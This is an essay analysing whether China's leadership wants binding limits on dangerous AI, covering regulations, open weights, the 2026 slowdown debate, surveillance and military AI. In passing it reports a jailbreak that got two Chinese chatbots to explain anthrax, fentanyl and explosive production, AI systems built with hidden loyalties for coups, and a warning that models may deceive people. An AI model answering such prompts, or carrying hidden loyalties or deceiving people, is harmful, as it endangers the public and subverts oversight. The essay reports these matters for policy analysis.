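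The most alarming warnings come from scientists. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Officials were vaguer. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The most specific official was Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the UN, who said in 2023 that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

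The scientists cannot commit the state to anything, but they have some influence on it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach the Party's leaders. Xue Lan, another scholar MIRI quotes, advises the State Council, and Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. The Party could silence these people if it found their warnings harmful, and it has let them speak. Letting them speak requires little of the Party, though, and makes China look responsible abroad.

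MIRI's list contains only three actions: the understanding with Biden on nuclear weapons, the Bletchley Declaration and the founding of a Chinese AI safety association. The first two required almost nothing of Beijing. MIRI's memo also makes Xi sound more accommodating than he was, because it quotes his sentence on human control but leaves out the next one, in which he objects to overstretching national security.

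There is decent evidence that Chinese concern about AI risk is more than diplomacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 Chinese and American policy and company documents, leaving out international declarations to capture what each side tells its own people. The two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. This is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, since the categories included ordinary matters such as reliability and transparency to users, and the documents date from April 2024 or earlier.

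### Whether the danger threatens Party rule

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, is responsible for protecting the Party from its enemies. According to *Китай отговори*, on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, he has said that uncontrolled misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. This shows that at least one senior official connects AI with the Party's survival. But misuse is done by people, and the Party already has censors, licences and police to control them. The hope that China's leaders will want limits on dangerous AI depends on their fearing systems that nobody is directing.

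There is also some sign that China's leaders fear losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found in a Chinese safety framework a worry that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". This is plausible, because a party that insists on commanding the army, the courts and the largest companies has an obvious reason to dislike AI that nobody can control.

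But fear for Party rule can also be a reason to race ahead on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's leaders as "acutely concerned with falling further behind the United States". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (August 2026) reported growing anxiety among Chinese officials that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could become a weapon against their country. A leader with that worry might want limits on such models everywhere, or might want China to have its own as soon as possible.

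The premise that China cannot remove the danger alone is better supported. An AI agent built in California can break into a hospital's computers in Chengdu regardless of the rules Beijing imposes on Chinese companies. China can strengthen its own networks but cannot stop an American training run. Since the most capable models are American, Beijing should value American restraint quite highly.

It is less clear how much China's leaders would give up for that restraint. A common ceiling near the American level would restrict Chinese developers little while they trail, but as much as the Americans if they caught up. If China's leaders favor limits only while China is behind, their support would be a poor basis for a lasting agreement.

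### What Chinese rules require of companies

The Party is willing to hurt China's technology companies when it thinks they threaten something it cares about. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest share offering in history. So the Party's choice of which AI dangers to regulate by law is fairly good evidence of its priorities.

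So far, the Chinese government has mostly used its binding AI rules to control political speech. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of those rules. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess their models, and Singer and colleagues describe the assessments as focused primarily on preventing such content. Under the 2024 technical standard for these assessments, a provider compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and shows that it refuses 95% of them. A model could pass this test and still be very good at hacking into power stations.

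This content control is different from safety against catastrophic harm, so China's strict AI rules don't prove that its leaders are concerned about catastrophe. The rules still matter in practice, because Chinese companies are used to testing a chatbot and registering it with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. If the leadership decided to add a test for hacking or bioweapons, officials could attach it to this existing procedure, while American officials would have to create one.

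China has done some of the preparatory work for limits on dangerous AI. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework, which Sheehan and Singer have analysed, lists nearly thirty risks and suggests countermeasures. One risk is that terrorists could learn from AI how to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the framework recommends keeping sensitive material out of training data. For loss of control, it recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

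The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, because the agencies released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the UN meetings a week later. The previous version led to a draft plan for standards within four months, and some standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within about a year. But labelling is cheap and suits a government that wants to know where information comes from. A real countermeasure to the risks of published model weights would cost Chinese companies a lot, and on this subject the framework recommends only that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

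### The safety association and the company pledges

The China AI Safety and Development Association first appeared publicly alongside the Paris summit of February 2025. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which had begun to test models together in a network that did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a way for China to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

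The association links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about the association, reported in June 2025 that it did not test models itself and that its relationship to the government was ambiguous. Some member institutions do run tests, which cover risks ranging from harm to China's national image to whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but outsiders often cannot judge how good these tests are.

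The association's leading figures care about catastrophic risks, which the French and Indian institutes founded at about the same time hardly mentioned, and they spent years lobbying for a body of this kind. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. The association represents China abroad but cannot delay a release at home, which is what one would expect from that motive. It would be much stronger evidence that China's leaders want limits on dangerous AI if they gave it the power to demand access to unreleased models.

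In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the pledges that mostly Western companies made in Seoul that May. Both include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and openness about what models can do. The Chinese commitments leave out the red lines that are central to the Seoul pledges, along with the steps a company will take if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while the government was trying to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown.

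These promises could still matter, because the industry alliance behind them works under the industry ministry. The alliance's earlier voluntary pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern holds, the companies' promises could become law within a few years, but without red lines the law would not forbid much.

### Open weights

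China's commercial interest conflicts most directly with preventing catastrophe when companies publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Chinese companies nevertheless kept publishing some of their best models through most of 2026. Graham Webster, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the government already has the power to stop these releases, and that not using it suggests officials are not worried enough about the security risks.

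Officials have begun to consider limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. In July The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about such restrictions. The stated concerns were national security and keeping control of valuable technology. Nine days later Xi told the Shanghai conference to "encourage open source". His next point was about security and control, as Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, though some observers thought the call for open source had ruled out restrictions. Webster wrote that the government knows development and security can conflict and insists on having both.

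In October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies and took comments until 15 November. The thresholds for models are 10²⁶ FLOP of computing, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online services.

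This step would require the largest sacrifice of any Beijing has proposed, since Chinese companies would lose some of their reach abroad, but it is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. The top-ten criterion makes sense for protecting a national asset, but a model could drop out of the top ten because competitors had improved, without becoming any less dangerous. The FLOP threshold shows that Chinese ministries are willing to define an advanced model by the compute used to train it, as a treaty on training runs would have to do. But the threshold is about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro, so most current Chinese models would probably fall below it. The exemption for online services fits either motive, since a company running an online service can cut off dangerous customers and also keep the model's weights secret from competitors.

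China has strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to release open models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's largest model, partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. This gives Beijing influence that it could not easily buy. The article also says that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. If those rules required companies to test models for dangerous capabilities and withhold the weights of any that failed, they would be better evidence than the export controls that China's leaders are concerned about dangerous AI.

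### The drive for adoption

Under its AI Plus plan, China's government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It hopes AI will help with weak prices and an ageing workforce. These goals are compatible with limits on AI up to a point, though critics cite them as proof that Beijing would never accept any. The government could put existing models into every factory in Guangdong and still agree to cap the largest training runs. The goals and the cap would conflict later if the factories needed abilities that only larger runs could produce, or if officials whose careers depended on adoption targets had to enforce the cap.

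### The September reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development and for cooperation with China to achieve it. Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder global AI governance and benefit no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

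Guo's sentence was a less clear rejection of a slowdown than many reports suggested, because Amodei had asked both for everyone to go more slowly and for Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. He thought that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". The state-run Global Times objected to the second request, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo's wording was also mostly routine. Another spokeswoman had already said in June that AI should not become an arena of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

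Guo's reply is still mild evidence against the hopeful argument. He could have welcomed a slower pace while rejecting the chip restrictions, which would have embarrassed Washington, where Trump had just said that "whoever wins AI, wins". NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he instead called for "open and inclusive" development. Two days may have been too short for him to get instructions to say more. But Xi had spoken of AI's staggering speed in July, and if the leadership wanted to slow it down, this was an easy chance to say so.

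Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's side of the problem to the Associated Press: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The question is fair, and Americans who want an agreement need to answer it.

### Sincere concern and strategic concern

A call for international safety rules is weak evidence that a leader fears losing control of AI. It would be about as easy to make for a leader who doesn't have that fear but wants to slow down a competitor that is ahead, or to look responsible to governments that might buy Chinese models, and such a leader would make it too.

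Speeches like Xi's are weak evidence that China's leaders sincerely want limits on dangerous AI, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a sincere leadership would make such a speech with a probability of 90%, and a purely strategic one with a probability of 80%. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 53% confident of sincerity after hearing it. If the seven official entries in MIRI's memo were independent and each as informative as that speech, together they would raise the figure to about 70%. But they come from one government repeating an agreed line, so it should stay much closer to 53%. Now suppose Beijing made a substantial sacrifice to limit dangerous AI, which a sincere leadership would do with a probability of 30% and a strategic one with a probability of 5%. That act alone would raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 86%.

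Chinese analysts have the same suspicion about Americans. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a pause within days of reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. An essay from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre, argues that defining AI risk has become "a new arena for international competition". Another CISS commentary describes both governments restricting each other's technology on security grounds. For example, Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese state database labelled a flaw in the model a planted backdoor.

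Two things count against the theory that Beijing talks about safety mainly to slow the Americans down. A government with that aim would press hardest when it was furthest behind, but if Lu is right, Chinese leaders took safety more seriously as the gap closed. It should also have been pleased when the head of a leading American company proposed to slow down, but Guo was not. A wish for status and customers explains both better, and Beijing could have that wish and also be truly concerned about safety. Most likely, Xi and some of his colleagues think loss of control is possible, but consider preventing it much less important than economic growth and catching up with the United States. Leaders with those priorities might accept limits that left China free to catch up, but would almost certainly refuse limits that kept it behind.

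Four kinds of behaviour would help to test this:

- Chinese regulators could hold back a model because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities, while foreign companies remained free to release similar ones. A government that merely wanted to slow its competitors would have no reason to do this.
- Beijing could propose a limit with a number in it, set low enough to constrain the next generation of Chinese models.
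- It could keep asking for limits after Chinese developers drew level or took the lead. A government that only wanted to slow the leader would lose interest.
- It could accept an offer that met its own stated conditions.

Washington could soon test whether China's leaders want limits on dangerous AI by offering audits of leading companies in both countries under identical rules. Bloomberg reported that in August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster demanded that the United States prove its AI companies follow "the same safety, disclosure and audit rules" before any substantive talks. The account often signals official thinking, although its posts do not bind anyone. If Washington made the offer, Beijing would have to accept scrutiny of its own developers or explain why it no longer wanted what the account had asked for. A refusal would be hard to interpret if the offer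 came with new chip restrictions, so the test would work best without them.

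## The argument that the Party would use AI to entrench its dominance

Many Americans who distrust an agreement with China think the Party wants advanced AI less for growth than to stay in power permanently. If they are right, fear of losing control of AI will not persuade China's leaders to accept limits, because that would mean giving up the most useful tool for ruling that any government has had.

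"Dominance" can mean three things in this argument, and each needs its own evidence:

- The Party could rule China permanently. Evidence would be surveillance and censorship that measurably reduce opposition, and machines taking over from the people whose refusal to obey could bring the Party down.
- China could gain military superiority in Asia, enough to take Taiwan or keep American forces away from it. Evidence would be doctrine, purchases and exercises, and above all AI weapons that work in large numbers.
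- Beijing could control the world order, by force or by making other countries depend on it. Evidence would be foreign governments changing their policies under that pressure. A wish for influence would not be enough, since Washington has the same wish.

A government can achieve one of these without the others. North Korea's ruling family has kept power for almost eighty years and controls nothing outside its borders.

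### The premises and the people who hold them

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Party puts keeping power above everything else.
2. Advanced AI removes limits on that power, such as the need for loyal officials, soldiers and workers.
3. The Party therefore expects to gain more from racing than from restraint.
4. So it would sign only agreements that bind others more than they bind China.

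Hardly anyone disputes that the Party puts keeping power first. In December 2012, a month after becoming general secretary, Xi told officials that the Soviet party fell partly because it had lost control of its army, and that nobody had been "man enough" to resist, according to leaked extracts of the speech. But a party that wants to stay in power could do so in many ways, so this priority alone is weak evidence of how it would use AI.

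Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that a dictator who had it could use robot police and AI lie detection to find every opponent. He called an early safety treaty fanciful because each side would fear that the other might race ahead and leave it permanently behind. He wanted Washington to wait until an American victory was certain, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting rules on safety and the spread of the technology.

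Dario Amodei has made this argument in three essays, during which his view of agreements has changed more than his view of the Party. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote mostly about authoritarian governments in general and warned that AI would improve their propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI, deny its adversaries chips, and eventually offer those adversaries the benefits of AI if they stopped competing.

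In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Party first, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He thought AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" in China. He was sceptical about most international cooperation on AI and did not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing it. He made a possible exception for biological weapons, because dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism either.

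By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recounts that he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the more ambitious was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted America to widen its lead over the next three to five years, which he thought would leave both sides more room to negotiate limits later. A second part followed on 30 November. In Amodei's summary, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the speed limit had become one of his principles for AI legislation.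 Anyone who cites Amodei to show that agreement with the Party is hopeless is therefore citing his January position. His company, Anthropic, still holds that democracies must lead in AI, as it wrote in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. It would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

American officials mostly assert the danger without arguing for it. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worried in June about China eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain'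 China pulling ahead in AI race*). At a congressional hearing the same month, both parties supported keeping that lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

Yet these beliefs have not stopped Washington from negotiating. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a House committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have AI, and in the same testimony called himself the person who manages the relationship with China on AI. The two governments agreed on the incident channel that same September.

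### Whether AI frees the Party from needing people

The premise about loyal officials and soldiers is the most original part of the argument. Amodei writes that autocrats need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison for five years. The leadership found other officers, the 38th Army marched without him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. His refusal changed little, but a hundred refusals might have changed the outcome, and a force of armed drones would include no one who could refuse.

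The best statistical evidence about AI and repression in China comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events and matched them with almost three million government procurement contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

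It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so places with more cameras could have more unrest even if the cameras deterred people. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest but doesn't depend on police spending. Weather that suited protest increased unrest less where local governments had already bought a lot of facial recognition, so the technology probably does deter protest. The size of the effect is less certain, because the database relies on news reports, and a local government that buys more cameras may also suppress more news.

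Beraja and his co-authors also found that companies that won facial-recognition contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. In this field, repression seems to have paid for some of China's technology, though many people in the West once expected it to hold that technology back.

Language models extend automated control to speech. In 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset built to help a language model flag sensitive posts. Its 133,000 examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A language model can often catch complaints that a keyword filter misses because they avoid the keywords. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American chatbots. DeepSeek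 and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

Some Chinese chatbots were much less guarded about weapons and drugs than about politics. In late 2025, China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, took about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make anthrax, fentanyl and explosives, using a simple trick prompt. Newer models may do better, but the contrast suggests that Chinese developers expected to get into more trouble for political answers than for dangerous ones.

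So far, surveillance technology has supplemented the loyal people who enforce the Party's rule rather than replacing them, and if anything has given them more work. Police in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, built what is probably the world's most intrusive surveillance system. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that the system flagged people for things like using too much electricity, and an officer then had to go and question them. The authorities also sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Uyghurs and other minorities.

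Surveillance also failed to prevent the protests of November 2022, when crowds in many cities demanded an end to China's zero-Covid restrictions. Police later used phone and camera data to trace some of the protesters. Within weeks of the protests, the government dropped most of the restrictions, though it had economic reasons as well.

### How permanent the rule could be

To make its rule permanent, the Party would have to guard against all the ways a dictatorship can end, and street protest is one of the less common. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed only about a tenth of them, while coups, which facial recognition on street corners does little to prevent, removed about two thirds.

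AI could also protect a leader against his generals if it obeyed him alone, but then the rest of the Party would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general. A leader with a loyal drone army could remove such a general without worrying about how other officers would react. The phrase "the Party would use AI to stay in power" leaves out this conflict between Xi and other Party leaders, who have most reason to fear the AI that would make him safest. It is unclear whether they could stop him from acquiring it.

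Americans have a version of the same problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Courts, elections and a free press give democracies more chances to stop a coup, but AI could weaken the most basic safeguard, which is that a coup needs many people to cooperate. Amodei accepts much of this, which is why he ranks democracies second on his list.

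Although these points don't make the Party less dangerous, they count against the usual remedy, an American lead so large that nobody can challenge it, because such a lead would give a few American companies and officials control of the most powerful AI systems.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI can create a different problem for permanent rule by giving an autocrat false confidence. Suppose a county official hides a wave of factory closures to protect his career. The provincial government feeds his figures into a model that forecasts unrest, and the model predicts calm. Beijing then cuts the county's relief money. Censors remove the complaints that follow, so the next version of the model is trained on a record with no complaints from the county. In a democracy, angry voters and journalists would probably interrupt this cycle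 at some point.

A government that deceives itself in this way is more likely to blunder, so calling its rule "permanent" may be an overstatement. But it could blunder for decades before it fell. It might also overestimate its chances in a war or an AI race, so this reply is less reassuring to foreigners than it first appears.

Succession is a further obstacle. Xi is 73. Even if AI systems kept his opponents quiet for the rest of his life, someone else would have to control those systems after his death, and the people fighting over who that should be would know how much was at stake.

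Today's evidence therefore supports the claim that AI makes the Party harder to remove. The stronger claim, that AI could make the Party impossible to remove, depends on machines that can police, fight and work without human help, and nobody has built these yet. The stronger claim still deserves attention because a mistake about it might be impossible to correct.

Amodei also wrote in his January essay that even if several powers had comparable AI and none could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people. If so, the Party could entrench itself at home even if it trailed in the AI race, as long as its AI was good enough for repression. This weakens the link between the fear of entrenchment and the case against agreements, because an American lead would not protect Chinese dissidents, and a ceiling on training runs might even delay the systems they have most to fear.

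### The army's plans for faster decisions

The evidence that China wants military advantage from AI is strong. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI matters as much as networks did in the previous generation of weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon described a Chinese concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which the army would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces, then strike them from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace together.

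The appeal is mostly speed. To attack a ship, a force has to detect it, identify it, choose a missile and get a commander's approval. If software cuts the first three steps from an hour to two minutes, the commander becomes the slowest part of the process, and his superiors will question whether they need his approval. The army also wants such help because it doubts the competence of some of its officers. Its newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

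The army's purchases match the doctrine. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, of the same order as the American military's spending on it. But Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read 59 articles by Chinese defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found considerable worry about poor data, fragile networks and AI systems that commanders could not trust. China has not fought a war since 1979, so outsiders cannot tell how far the army has solved these problems.

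This supports the claim that China seeks superiority in Asia and could use AI to get closer to it. The United States has similar plans, and an agreement on the safety of commercial models is unlikely to make either government give them up. Amodei went further in September, writing that a Chinese lead would enable China to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts that a lead in AI would lead to military domination but never shows it. Someone has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move everything to the battlefield, and a better model does none of that alone. This objection works against claims about conquering the world but is much weaker for a war over Taiwan, because China already has the factories and makes most of the world's small commercial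 drones. A modest lead in AI might therefore be worth more to China than to America. Nuclear weapons would still deter a direct attack on the United States, unless AI made it possible to track submarines or disable early-warning satellites. Amodei thinks this is possible but admits that he is not sure.

### Influence abroad

Beijing openly wants to lead in AI. As China Media Project points out, the State Council's 2017 AI plan named international standing as the main benefit, ahead of security and growth. A year later Xi told the Politburo that AI could have a "lead goose effect", referring to the bird that the rest of the flock follows. Even China's safety rules serve this purpose. An official commentary on the September 2025 safety framework said the framework would win international trust and lay the foundation "for Chinese AI to expand globally".

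China already exports AI surveillance technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest. Selling this technology to a government that fears unrest helps it stay in power and gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but the buyers sought out the technology and the sellers wanted the money.

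Open models could create dependence on a larger scale. Kendra Schaefer wrote in DigiChina that their popularity gave China a rare chance to tie other countries to its technology, though she added that its earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, noticed a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in a new Chinese initiative on AI agents. Autocrats will probably read that as a promise that Beijing won't ask how they use the technology they buy.

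All this is good evidence that Beijing wants influence and would like a world in which nobody criticises one-party rule. Evidence of control over the world order would require a case in which Beijing threatened to cut a country off from its models and got a concession in return, and no clear case is known. Published weights are also poorly suited to such threats, because a customer who has downloaded them can keep using them after a dispute.

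### Whether racing looks like a good bet

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the Party expects to gain from racing. A government that badly wants dominance can still prefer limits if it thinks it would probably lose the race or that everyone would lose control of the resulting AI.

Suppose the Party wants dominance as much as its critics fear. For illustration, suppose it values its own dominance at +100, American dominance at −100, and AI that escapes everyone's control at −300. Limits that both sides keep, and that leave neither dominant, are worth 0.

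| What the Party expects | China wins | America wins | Control lost | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is ahead and loss of control is unlikely | 70% | 28% | 2% | +36 |
| It is ahead and loss of control is quite likely | 55% | 25% | 20% | −30 |
| It is behind and loss of control is unlikely | 30% | 68% | 2% | −44 |
| It is behind and loss of control is quite likely | 30% | 50% | 20% | −80 |

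The Party would rather race than keep to such limits only if it thought it was ahead and dismissed the danger. But if the limits would keep China permanently in second place, and the Party valued that outcome at, say, −60, it would accept them only if it were behind and also feared losing control. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently second. If the Party thought America would cheat and win, it would value signing at about −100, and racing would look better in all four cases.

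Since China currently trails in AI, the dominance argument holds only if the Party believes that it will soon be ahead, that any limits on offer would preserve the American lead, or that the United States would break its commitments. These beliefs have little to do with whether the Party is authoritarian. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao is not an official, and he was talking about stopping an American victory, which limits could do as well as racing.

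American rhetoric makes an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper's summary, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chips are taken away. In the model, a larger prize for the winner also leaves less room for an agreement. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent says that nothing else would matter, they are telling Beijing that the prize is enormous. Belief in such a prize also helped to produce the chip restrictions, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, and Chinese leaders could reasonably see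 those restrictions as an attempt to win.

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks both governments have misjudged the race. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the strategy of beating China to the most advanced AI fundamentally flawed, because developers are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them, so the winner would not control the AI it had built. If the Party accepted this argument, it would have more reason than most governments to be afraid. Its leaders, unlike democratic politicians who lose an election, might lose their freedom or their lives if they lost control of the country.

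In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania responds by asking why the Chinese state, which suppresses many harms, including some trivial ones, isn't already slowing AI down. Perhaps its leaders think they would keep control, or that the danger is still distant. Farrell, Newman and Wallace wrote about distorted information on society, not about AI safety, but their argument can be extended to suggest that officials who depend on promotion may be telling Xi that the systems are safe. The claim that the Party must fear uncontrollable AI is therefore a sound account of its interests but weak evidence of what it believes now. Those beliefs could change quickly after a serious accident inside China.

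### What the Party might still sign

Even if the Party wants to use AI for repression, it doesn't follow that it would sign only agreements that bind others more. Facial recognition and automated censorship work with models far smaller than frontier models, so a limit on the largest training runs would barely affect either. A ban on using AI to design pathogens would not take away anything the Party needs to rule China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that even while attacking Amodei's September proposal, the state newspaper China Daily wrote that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

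Some agreements would restrict uses of AI that help the Party keep power. In January Amodei proposed an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism, and suggested treating some large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. The case for such a norm is strong, given what has happened to the Uyghurs. But the Party would almost certainly refuse it, and a negotiator who put it in the same treaty as limits on dangerous training runs would probably lose both. Negotiating them separately is morally troubling, because other governments would be making a deal about shared dangers with a Party that went on using AI against its own citizens.

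Given these replies, the dominance argument is a poor reason to expect the Party to refuse every limit, but still a good reason to worry about how long it would keep one. If the Party accepted a limit only because it was behind, it would have less reason to keep it once Chinese developers caught up. It would also gain more from secretly breaking the limit than a government with no interest in dominance would. American leaders who believe that the country that wins in AI will dominate would face a similar temptation.

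## Whether authoritarian governments keep arms-control promises

An AI agreement with China would be of little use to other governments if the Party dropped the agreed limit once China caught up, or secretly ignored it from the start. Many Americans expect one or the other. The Washington Times (2023) reported that when Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks in November 2023, critics warned the White House not to trust China to keep any deal. This warning reflects a broader claim that authoritarian governments keep their promises less well than democracies do. Political scientists have tested versions of this claim, and arms control provides about a century of cases.

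### Trust without goodwill

For the purposes of a treaty, trusting a government means expecting it to behave in a certain way, which doesn't require wishing it well. A bank that lends a man money against his house expects him to repay, even if he hates bankers, because he would otherwise lose the house. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it in 1987.

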